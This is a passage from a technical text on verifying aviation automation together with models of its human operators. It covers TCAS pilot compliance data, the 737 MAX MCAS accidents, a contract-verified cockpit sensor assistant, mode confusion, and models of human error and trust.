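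The effect of a late response is easy to work out. A rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared. An aircraft in level flight therefore takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate and gains 39 feet while doing so. If the pilot starts $d$ seconds after the advisory, the height gained after $t$ seconds, once the climb is established, is

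$$h(t) = 25\,(t-d) - 39 \ \text{feet}$$

An aircraft that is descending when it receives a climb advisory does worse, because it keeps losing height until the pilot reacts and then needs 6.2 seconds to reverse. The table shows how much height changes by the time the aircraft pass each other, for an advisory that comes 15 or 25 seconds earlier.

| Pilot's delay | Level flight, 15 s warning | Level flight, 25 s warning | Descending at 1,500 ft/min, 25 s warning |
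|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | +211 ft | +461 ft | +220 ft |
| 8 s | +136 ft | +386 ft | +70 ft |
| 10 s | +86 ft | +336 ft | −30 ft |

Researchers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the warning comes 15 seconds ahead, the intruder is level at the same height and the pilot starts to respond after 10 seconds, the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically. Each second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet from level flight and by 50 feet from the descent. Manoeuvring too gently matters less, since pulling at half the assumed acceleration reduces the separation by 39 feet in total.

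### What radar recordings show

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management across Europe, compared real pilots with the standard pilot in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). When an aircraft receives an advisory, its transponder can report this to radar stations on the ground. The study used twelve months of these reports from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering over nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a pilot may not have time to respond to a shorter one.

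Any one crew rarely receives an advisory. An earlier edition of the data, described in *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), contained one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

The study judged responses in two ways. Method A follows guidance from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, and EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time with the speed that the advisory requires. Method B also considers how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the advisory came. Under this method, a response counts as correct if the vertical speed has changed by at least as much as it would with a 5-second delay followed by a 0.25 g acceleration. Both methods tolerate a shortfall of 300 feet per minute, so a pilot told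 to climb at 1,500 feet per minute need only exceed 1,200.

| Response to first advisory | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | counted above | counted above | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 38% in the first column became the best-known result, but Method A can fail even a pilot who responds perfectly. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS often issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height, 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft, because it projects the current motion forward. In the cases that Method A classed as opposite, the average vertical speed at the time of the advisory was above 2,100 feet per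 minute. A standard pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute waits 5 seconds and then reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute each second. After 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which Method A counts as flying in the opposite direction, although the aircraft is level by 12 seconds.

That explains much of the improvement between 8 and 12 seconds. Pilots were following 42% of upward-sense level-off advisories at 8 seconds and 68% at 12 seconds, but about a fifth of climb advisories at both times. The later measurement also leaves out 172 advisories that had ended by then, so the two measurements do not cover quite the same encounters. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, and IATA now recommends Method B to airlines.

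Climb and descend advisories gave worse results, and the choice of method does not account for this. Even under Method B, pilots were following only 29% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories after 8 seconds. About a quarter of climb advisories had produced no measurable response by then, and more time would not have made most of the 35 pilots in that group match the standard model. Four seconds later, 20 had still not responded, 2 were moving the wrong way, and the advisory had ended for the other 13.

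A second advisory that strengthens or reverses the first should be more urgent, because the first manoeuvre has proved insufficient. The study recorded 29 such advisories that lasted long enough to judge the pilot's response. In 18, the pilot responded too weakly or in the opposite direction.

The consequences of poor compliance are harder to measure. In close encounters with a climb advisory, the average vertical separation was 625 feet when pilots followed the advisory and 297 feet when they did not respond, but the first average comes from two encounters and the second from 17. Many advisories also come when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway, so failing to follow one does not mean that a crash was imminent.

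The radar updated only every four seconds, and the study could not determine what the pilots were thinking. Recordings from the aircraft would give better timing, but airlines rarely release them. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, still gave the same figures when it revised *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* in March 2025. IATA planned to add Method B measures to its flight-data dashboard in 2025, which would let participating airlines track their own crews' performance.

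The response model also assumes that the system is switched on. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% flew for more than five minutes with TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. Another 0.6% reported a mode that displays traffic but never issues an instruction, which Michalski and Drozdowski attribute mostly to crews selecting the wrong setting.

### Why pilots do not follow advisories

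European rules require pilots to respond to a warning immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In a safety bulletin, EASA calls the crew's timely response the most important factor in how well the system performs. Pilots deviate from this rule for reasons that have little to do with distrust.

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots about collision-avoidance advisories in 2017, and 3,800 from 90 countries replied. SKYbrary's summary, *TCAS RA Survey*, reports that in 45% of the cases where pilots did not follow an advisory, they chose to rely on seeing the other aircraft. In 15% the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. In the survey's analysis, about 38% of the reasons were possibly legitimate, including terrain, false advisories and closely spaced runways, but having the traffic in sight was not. EASA warns that a pilot may be looking at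 the wrong aircraft, and a pilot may also misjudge how the two paths will cross.

The survey estimated that pilots fail to follow around 11% of advisories, far fewer than the radar data suggest. Pilots who volunteer for a survey may differ from the rest. They are also likely to remember refusing an advisory, but a response that was three seconds late may have felt correct at the time.

Some crews fail to follow an advisory without choosing to disregard it. According to *TCAS RA Not Followed*, another SKYbrary article, crews may doubt the system's credibility, but they may also miss the advisory among other alarms, misread the display, receive a contradictory instruction from a controller, or try to comply and fly the manoeuvre badly. In June 2011 a controller's error put an Airbus A319 and a business jet on conflicting courses over Switzerland. The TCAS advisory was for the jet to climb,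 but the controller cleared its crew to descend and they did. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, and neither crew saw the other aircraft.

Training explains part of the problem. According to the survey, pilots react better in flight if their simulator instructors do not announce that an advisory is coming. Pilots also rarely practise the more demanding advisories. For example, those that take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude appear in only around 30% of training sessions. To reduce crews' workload, Airbus offers an autopilot and flight-director function that helps crews fly the advisory, and another function that reduces how many advisories they receive in congested airspace.

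### Why an average compliance rate understates the risk

Simulations for testing collision-avoidance systems also need a model of how pilots respond. Some models assume that every pilot responds. A more cautious engineer might apply the average compliance rate from radar data to every encounter. Londner and Moss tested whether using this average is good enough.

The study used 80,955 encounters that American radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, limited to those in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots complied 56% of the time under a lenient definition, which required a vertical speed of 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

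They used these records to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence each other, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A program chose the arrows that best fitted the data. In the resulting network, the probability of a response depended on five features of the encounter: whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical motion, whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, whether the advisory was to climb or to descend, the horizontal distance, and the aircraft's vertical speed. A table gives the probability of a response for each combination of these features.

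The probabilities ranged from 4% to almost 100%. The lowest was for pilots whom TCAS told to climb while they were descending towards one of two parallel runways, less than a nautical mile from the other aircraft. Complying would normally mean abandoning the landing because of an aircraft that they could often see. The highest was for pilots in the same position whom TCAS told to descend. That figure overstates how often they responded, because an aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute or more meets the 400-foot criterion without any reaction from its pilot.

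Londner and Moss then ran nearly four million simulated encounters and analysed those that the table could cover. They compared the table with a flat rate of 66%, the table's average for those encounters, so the two models had the same overall compliance and differed only in how it was spread across encounters. The remaining collision risk was higher with the table than with the flat rate, by 21% when both aircraft carried TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

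The reason is a covariance, like the one that Strigini and colleagues found between the errors of people and machines. For each encounter, let $r$ be the probability that the pilot responds and $b$ the amount by which a response lowers the probability of a near collision. The average reduction in risk is

$$\mathbb{E}[rb] = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(r,b)$$

Assuming a flat response rate keeps only the first term. If pilots respond less often in the encounters where a response would help most, the covariance is negative and the flat rate overstates the benefit.

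In an invented example, pilots face 100 encounters. Without a response, the chance of a near collision is 1% in each of 90 mild encounters and 60% in each of 10 severe ones. A response always prevents it. If pilots never responded, one would expect 6.9 near collisions. If they responded to 66% of both mild and severe encounters, one would expect 2.3. If they responded to 67% of the mild encounters and 57% of the severe ones, the average response rate would still be 66%, but one would expect 2.9. The ten-point lower response rate in severe encounters thus raises the remaining risk by over a fifth.

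The real effect could be larger or smaller than the simulated one. Many of the radar encounters with low compliance were safe, and the pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight. The simulation applied the same low rates to head-on encounters that required a response, where real pilots might comply more often. On the other hand, every simulated pilot who responded did so after exactly 5 seconds and at 0.25 g. In the data, pilots counted as compliant if they reached 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds, and many of them must have responded more slowly than the simulated pilots.

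The choice of pilot model also affects the design. In some encounters a climb might give slightly more separation than a descent, but pilots might be more likely to obey an instruction to descend. Designers who assume pilots obey both equally would choose the climb, although the descent would be safer overall.

### Adding pilot delay to a proof

Jeannin and colleagues proved two versions of their rule for safe ACAS X advisories, one for pilots who respond immediately and one for pilots who respond after a delay. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer described a method that bounds a neural network's advisories over small regions and then calculates every position the aircraft could reach. The method can also account for pilot delay and sensor error.

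The usual technique is to add a clock to the model. Until the clock reaches a limit $D$, the aircraft may either continue as before or begin to obey the new advisory, and the proof must hold no matter when in that period it begins to obey. By the formula from the start of this section, an aircraft flying level at the intruder's height needs at least $d + 5.6$ seconds to gain 100 feet, where $d$ is the pilot's delay in seconds. A proof that covers delays of up to 5 seconds therefore requires an advisory at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet, and one that covers delays of up to 10 seconds requires it at least 15.6 seconds before.

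If the proof assumes that pilots take longer to respond, the system must warn them earlier, when a conflict between the aircraft is less certain, so more of its warnings will be unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet in height. If unnecessary warnings teach pilots to hesitate, allowing for slow responses in the proof could lead more pilots to respond slowly.

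Assuming an upper limit on the delay is also different from assuming an average. Some simulations let the delay vary at random. If a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting in each second, the average delay is 5 seconds, as in the standard model, but 16% of pilots will not have started after 10 seconds. A proof that assumes a limit of 10 seconds would not cover them.

A clock also doesn't cover pilots who never respond, who respond too weakly, or who follow a controller in the other direction. Widening $H$ to include all of them would also permit a pilot who dives towards the other aircraft, and then no advisory could be proved safe. For such behaviour the useful result is a probability, which depends on data like those EUROCONTROL and Londner and Moss collected. A proof can still cover the cases where the pilot does respond.

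### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard died. In both cases, false data from a sensor caused a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software, with no machine learning.

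Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees each time, and could start again 5 seconds after the pilot had corrected it. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

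Boeing's safety assessment depended on how the crew responded. After reviewing the assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with normal control movements, trim the aircraft at once and follow a procedure they knew from memory. Pilots were supposed to react within about four seconds, in line with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, according to the September 2020 final report of the US House committee that investigated the MAX.

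Boeing already had evidence that some pilots might not respond within four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within 10.

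The simulator tests behind the official assessment were also easier than a real failure. According to the NTSB, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not experience the other alarms that such a sensor sets off.

The accident crews faced several warnings at once. On the Lion Air flight, the captain's control column began to shake just after take-off, warning falsely of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides disagreed about speed and altitude. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The captain corrected its nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter them as strongly. A different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and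 landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the warnings that followed the first crash, and they too switched off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the air loads. The flight recorder indicates that power later returned to the electric trim and that MCAS then lowered the nose again.

### Why a proof of the software would have passed

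In both accidents MCAS did what its designers had specified. A proof that the code commanded the right stabiliser movement for every sensor reading would have been correct and would have established $S$. The errors were in $E$, the assumption that the sensor gave correct readings or failed rarely enough to ignore, and in $H$, the assumption that the pilot would recover within seconds.

A closed-loop proof might not have done better. If an engineer had modelled the aircraft, the faulty sensor and a pilot who always reacts in four seconds, the model might well have been safe and the tool would have reported success. The analysis becomes informative when the engineer uses it to calculate the longest pilot delay from which the aircraft can still recover. Boeing could have compared that limit with the 10-second delay in its own simulator. The model would also need to let MCAS activate repeatedly,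 since an analysis of one activation misses the struggle that wore down the Lion Air crew.

Even then, $E$ and $H$ are harder to separate than the formula suggests. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also produced the false stall warning and the conflicting instrument readings, which slowed the crew's diagnosis. Treating the sensor failure and the crew's slow response as independent would underestimate the danger for the same reason that a flat compliance rate does.

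By the time the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software so that safety depended much less on the pilot's response. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone. Engineers can verify these properties of the software, so they need to assume less about how the crew will respond.

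### What the law now requires

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, directs the FAA to require a new safety assessment when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must consider the effects of failures on the whole aircraft and "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. They must also disclose details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS did.

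The Act does not specify how long a realistic response takes, and no single number would suit every failure. In August 2024 the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments and issued an advisory circular explaining how to comply. Under the circular, a manufacturer can count on a crew's corrective action in its assessment if the crew has the information and time to act and does not need exceptional skill or strength. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had assumed that the crew would need neither. Whether the FAA catches a similar mistake under this guidance will therefore depend on what evidence it requires for each claim.

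The NTSB's 2019 recommendations ask manufacturers to consider all the alerts and indications that a failure could produce together, and to check how pilots respond to the combination. A regulator can examine thousands of recorded pilot responses to TCAS, but a new function has no such record. The first evidence has to come from simulator trials that include the alerts, with pilots who do not know what is about to fail.

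## A cockpit assistant verified together with its pilot

Boeing recorded its assumption about pilots in a safety assessment, outside any model that a verification tool could search. Engineers can instead model the pilot as a component with its own contract and check which conclusions fail when the pilot breaks that contract. A NASA-funded project did this for a cockpit assistant that warns the pilot about unreliable position sensors. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) verified a first version with fixed rules. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) added learning and examined what happens when the pilot does not answer.

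### What the assistant does

The project concerns urban air mobility, or short passenger flights across cities. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the aircraft also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial unit, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements. The assistant compares the three positions. In the 2021 version, it counts a sensor as reliable if its position agrees with at least one other sensor's, within a tolerance that depends on the height above ground. The assistant can therefore never count only one sensor as reliable, and the team proved this for each of the three. The rule would also favor two sensors with the same error over one that is right.

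If the sensor in use fails the comparison, the assistant alerts the pilot, recommends another sensor and waits for an answer. The pattern comes from Crew Resource Management, which trains airline crews to share information, wait for an acknowledgement and leave the final decision to the pilot in command.

The 2025 version sorts position errors into four ranges: normal, level 1, level 2 and safety, the most serious. The assistant never alerts the pilot to an error in the normal range and always alerts the pilot to one in the safety range. For levels 1 and 2, it learns from the pilot's answers whether this pilot wants an alert, separately for each sensor. A bar on the display is red at the levels where the assistant will give an alert and green where it will not.

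### The contracts

The formal model contains the assistant, the pilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. The team described these parts and their connections in AADL, a standard language for designing embedded computer systems, and wrote the contracts for the tool AGREE (Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment). Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person, so the pilot's contract describes how they expect the pilot to behave.

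In slightly simplified form, let $a_t$ be the sensor in use at step $t$, $m_t$ the sensor that the assistant recommends and $r_t$ the pilot's answer. The pilot's contract is

$$r_t \in \{\text{agree},\ \text{disagree}\} \iff \text{the assistant reported } a_{t-1} \text{ as unreliable at step } t-1$$

In other words, the pilot answers every alert one step later and never answers without one. The assistant's contract is

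$$a_t = \begin{cases} m_{t-1} & \text{if } m_{t-1} \text{ exists and } r_t = \text{agree} \\ a_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main requirement on the two together allows an unreliable sensor to be in use only if at least one of these is true:

- the pilot disagreed with the alert;
- the sensor was still reliable one step earlier;
- no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

To see why the contracts imply this, suppose that the sensor in use is unreliable now and was also unreliable one step ago, when a reliable one was available. The assistant recommends only reliable sensors, so it cannot have just switched to this one, which must already have been in use. The pilot therefore received an alert and, under the contract, has answered it. Agreeing would have replaced the sensor, so the pilot must have disagreed, which the requirement permits.

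The pilot's contract requires an answer, but not necessarily a correct one. A pilot who wrongly rejected every alert could fly on a faulty sensor indefinitely without violating the contract or the requirement.

AGREE automates this kind of argument. It uses each component's contract in place of its internal workings, translates the contracts and the requirement into a language for systems that run in steps, and passes the result to a model checker and a solver such as Z3. The search stays small because the tool never examines all the components in full detail at once. The proof shows that the requirement holds if the assistant and the pilot both satisfy their contracts. In the notation $E, H, S \vdash R$, $H$ is the pilot's contract and $S$ is the assistant's.

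### From the contract to the software

The team wrote the assistant in Soar, a rule-based system designed to imitate human reasoning. To check that the real assistant keeps its contract, they built a translator that turns Soar rules into input for the model checker nuXmv. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on one in which the pilot abandons a landing because a damaged vehicle is blocking the pad.

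The team found nine errors, five of them in the assistant's design. In one, the assistant did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it, although its contract required this. Another error was in the pilot's contract, which had the pilot choosing a landing site one step too late. Two were in the translator. A wrongly declared variable also made the model checker "prove" properties that should have failed, so a successful proof can indicate an error in the model. The team detected wrongly typed variables because the tool proved some properties immediately.

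The two proofs were also only loosely linked. The Soar assistant did not represent a recommended sensor, so the team could not check the contract above word for word. They verified a similar property, that the assistant does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say this captures the intent of the contract but does not match it exactly. The guarantee for the assistant and pilot together therefore does not strictly carry over to the software.

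The pilot's contract needs evidence too. The team suggests running simulator trials and designing the interface so that the pilot cannot break some parts of the contract. For example, the display could disable the "abort landing" button except during a landing, which removes the need to assume that pilots will press it only then. However, an interface cannot force a pilot to answer an alert.

### When the pilot does not answer

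Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this part of the contract with AMASE, an extension of AGREE for analysing faults. They added a fault that lets the pilot stay silent during an alert, then checked the requirements again. The requirement that the pilot answers alerts failed, as it must by definition. The requirement about unreliable sensors also failed, and the tool produced a two-step counterexample for it.

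| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant's judgement of sensor 1 | unreliable | unreliable |
| Range of the error | level 1 | level 2 |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier | yes | yes |
| Pilot's answer | none | none |
| Silence breaks the pilot's contract | no | yes |
| Requirement | holds | fails |

At step 0, sensor 1 has just become unreliable. The pilot has had no alert to answer yet, so the silence is normal. Entries in the step 0 column that refer to an earlier step are only starting values. The assistant then recommends sensor 2. At step 1, the pilot should have answered but has not. The assistant changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so it keeps sensor 1. None of the three permitted reasons for this applies, because the sensor was already unreliable, a reliable one was available, and the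 pilot did not disagree.

Throughout the trace, the assistant satisfies its contract and the sensors behave as the model allows. The failure does not amount to an accident, because the errors are in the two middle ranges, where a pilot might reasonably prefer not to hear about them, and the model contains nothing for the aircraft to hit. The trace shows that meeting the requirement depends on the pilot's answer.

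### Switching after five seconds

In the 2025 design, the assistant can switch to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not respond to an alert within 5 seconds. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this in flight simulator trials with no pilot input, but they do not report a proof that includes it.

Their description leaves some doubt about whether the switch would prevent the counterexample. The assistant acts alone only if the error is "within a safety threshold", a phrase they also use for the range in which it must always alert the pilot. If the phrase means that range here, the assistant would not switch in the counterexample, where the errors reach only level 2. If it means that the error is small enough to be safe, the assistant would not switch when the error is largest. A formal version of the rule would have to specify which meaning applies.

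The switch also changes what the safety argument assumes. Before, the assistant could be wrong about a sensor without consequence as long as the pilot rejected the alert. With the switch, the assistant treats 5 seconds of silence as consent, so the argument assumes that either the assistant is right or the pilot objects within that time. TCAS also gives pilots 5 seconds to start obeying an instruction, and many take longer, even though obeying an instruction is easier than deciding whether an alert is correct.

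The comparison of three sensors is the weak point of this assumption. If lidar and the inertial unit share an error, the assistant will judge a correct GPS position unreliable and abandon it after 5 seconds. The missing check in the 2021 software would also matter more in an assistant that acts alone, because nobody could reject a bad recommendation.

### The learning that the proof leaves out

The assistant learns through trial and error. The experiments used a simulated pilot instead of a real one, with a script that required an alert whenever the error reached a set value. The assistant decided whether to give an alert and received a score of +1 if its decision matched the script and −1 if not. After training, Ganeriwala and colleagues increased the error step by step and confirmed that the assistant's alerts matched the script.

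The verified model does not include any of this learning. Its contracts specify what the assistant does in the normal and safety ranges and cover the exchange of alerts and answers, but they do not describe how an answer changes later alerts. This can be an advantage. If a contract allows either decision at levels 1 and 2, a proof that relies only on that contract holds whatever the assistant learns, so engineers do not have to verify the learning algorithm again each time its preferences change.

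However, such a proof cannot show that the assistant learns anything sensible. One set of pilot preferences in the study calls for a GPS alert at level 1 but not at level 2, where the error is larger, and the contracts described would permit this. The requirement about unreliable sensors also applies only to sensors that the assistant judges unreliable. An assistant that has learned to treat level 2 errors as acceptable can therefore keep using a sensor with those errors and still satisfy the requirement. Pilots who reject alerts because they are busy would teach it to do this. The fixed rule for the safety range limits the harm.

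### Mode confusion

The idea of including the operator in a formal model predates the cockpit assistant. In the 1990s, researchers began using it to find automation surprises, in which a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A common cause is mode confusion, where the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) described both the automation and the pilot's idea of it as state machines, so that a computer could compare them.

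*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies model checking to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. The autopilot has a capture function, which the pilot arms with a button, that makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling mode and at the same time disarms capture, because the new mode takes over levelling off. If the pilot then selects a new climb rate, the autopilot leaves the levelling mode and climbs with no altitude limit.

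A pilot could reasonably have a simpler mental model, in which capture stays on from when it is armed until the aircraft arrives. The table shows what the autopilot does, what it displays and what the pilot expects during one sequence of events.

| Event | Autopilot mode | "Armed" display | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | climb | blank | no | no |
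| Pilot arms capture | climb | ALT | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | levelling | blank | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects a new climb rate | climb | blank | **no** | **yes** |

The "armed" display is blank in both of the last two rows, although the aircraft will level off in one but not the other. Only a separate display of the autopilot mode distinguishes them. In the simulator, the captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. The aircraft passed its assigned 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although it had.

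Rushby used a tool called Murφ to check that the last two columns of the table agree in every state the model can reach. It found the sequence above in 0.24 seconds. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by hand and proposed a repair that kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Murφ found that this repair created another mismatch, because selecting "hold altitude" on the way up now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. After another change, the tool found a mismatch that arose when the pilot pressed the capture button a second time. The final version had seven states and no mismatches.

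Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. A light that shows when capture is armed solved the problem, but only under the new assumption that the pilot looks at it before every action.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann focused on the interface. In their method, an analyst first decides which machine states the operator needs to tell apart, then checks whether the display and the operator's instructions are enough to do so. If the display reads the same in two states where a button has different effects, even an attentive operator cannot predict what the button will do.

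Not every mismatch is dangerous. An analysis of the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, found 116 violations of properties meant to prevent mode confusion. The researchers modelled eight driving scenarios and judged 62 of the violations potentially dangerous.

### Task models and generated errors

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the machine is doing, but people also make mistakes when they know this. To study these mistakes, analysts write a task model, which breaks a job into activities and actions and gives the conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each one. For the cockpit assistant, answering an alert might consist of reading it, comparing the positions on the map and pressing "agree" or "disagree". A program can then alter the task model to generate errors, and a model checker can search for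 any that cause harm.

*Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (Bolton and Bass) generates errors by having the operator misapply the conditions, for example by starting an activity too early. *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, Houser and Molinaro, 2019) generates a wider set of departures from the task. This method found both known failures and previously unidentified ones when applied to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter. Earlier work of this kind on a radiation therapy machine found a harmful operator error and a design change that prevented it.

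The number of versions of a procedure to check grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. If an operator may skip at most one step of a ten-step procedure, there are 11 versions, counting the correct one. If the operator may skip any number of steps, there are 1,024, and repeated or reordered steps add more. Analysts therefore usually limit the number of errors in one run, and the proof then does not cover an operator who makes more.

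A search of this kind shows whether an error can cause harm but not how likely it is. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds likelihood by combining task models with human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people make particular errors. Probabilistic model checkers can then calculate the chance of each outcome.

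### Probabilities of attention and trust

Probability also gives a way to model attention. As an invented example, suppose that in each second an attentive pilot has a 2% chance of becoming distracted and a distracted one has an 8% chance of returning. In the long run the pilot is distracted for $0.02/(0.02+0.08) = 20\%$ of the time. If attentive pilots answer at once and the alert itself does not attract attention, the chance that an alert is still unanswered after $n$ seconds is

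$$q(n) = 0.2 \times 0.92^{\,n}$$

This gives 13% after 5 seconds and 9% after 10. Waiting longer helps slowly, because a distracted pilot may stay distracted for a while.

The same figures can show the benefit of the five-second switch. Suppose that 5% of alerts are wrong, whether or not the pilot answers. The pilot leaves about 132 of every 1,000 alerts unanswered. Without the switch, an unreliable sensor stays in use after about 125 of these, while with it, the assistant abandons a good sensor after about 7. If both mistakes were equally harmful, switching would be better as long as fewer than half of the *unanswered* alerts were wrong. That share is hard to measure, because silence and wrong alerts may both be more common in confusing situations.

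Trust is harder to model because it depends on a person's whole experience with a system. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a logic for statements such as "with at least a given probability, the user will eventually trust the robot to complete the task". It treats trust as a belief about whether another agent can and will do something, and the belief changes with what the user observes. Because that belief can depend on the entire history, the model does not have a finite set of states. The paper shows that the general checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, but it also identifies restricted versions that a computer can solve. Any answer still depends on the preferences the analyst assigned to the user.

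### Learning the human model

Two studies from 2025 tried to replace hand-written models of people with learned ones, although only one used data from people. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) started from an existing simulation of a driver following another car. The simulation runs in ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception and decision-making written as software. A learning algorithm fed the simulation sequences of inputs, recorded the responses and built a state machine that reproduced them. It then ran random sequences to look for differences between the state machine and the simulation. When the following distance, measured in time, could take four levels, the learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

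The researchers then used the tool UPPAAL to find a strategy for the car's controller. UPPAAL treats the problem as a game in which the controller must keep the car from overtaking the one ahead, whatever the other players do. The strategy leaves the driver alone when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the gap is getting short, and brakes when a collision is close.

The guarantee covers "whatever the driver does" only within the 13 states. Unlike a real driver, the learned driver model always responds the same way to the same history, and the researchers added its reaction times by hand. Their method includes testing the controller against the full simulation and refining the driver model after each failure, but they had not yet done this or tested the controller with real drivers.

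Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, did collect data from people. Fifty-one participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors, and chose how widely the robots spread out. They reported changes in their trust as they worked and did subtractions on the side. The model of trust, in its simplest form, is

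$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

where $T$ is trust and $P$ is recent performance compared with the longer-term average. The numbers $A$, $B$ and $G$ differ depending on whether performance is above or below that average, so the model can describe people who lose trust faster than they gain it.

Williams and colleagues classed 59.2% of the participants as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and about 8% as optimistic. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and only 4 people out of 49, so the grouping seems to leave out two participants. For the pessimistic group, the fitted value of $B$ is negative both above and below average performance. Taken literally, this means that a slightly better result would lower their trust within each condition, which may reflect noise in the data more than how people behave.

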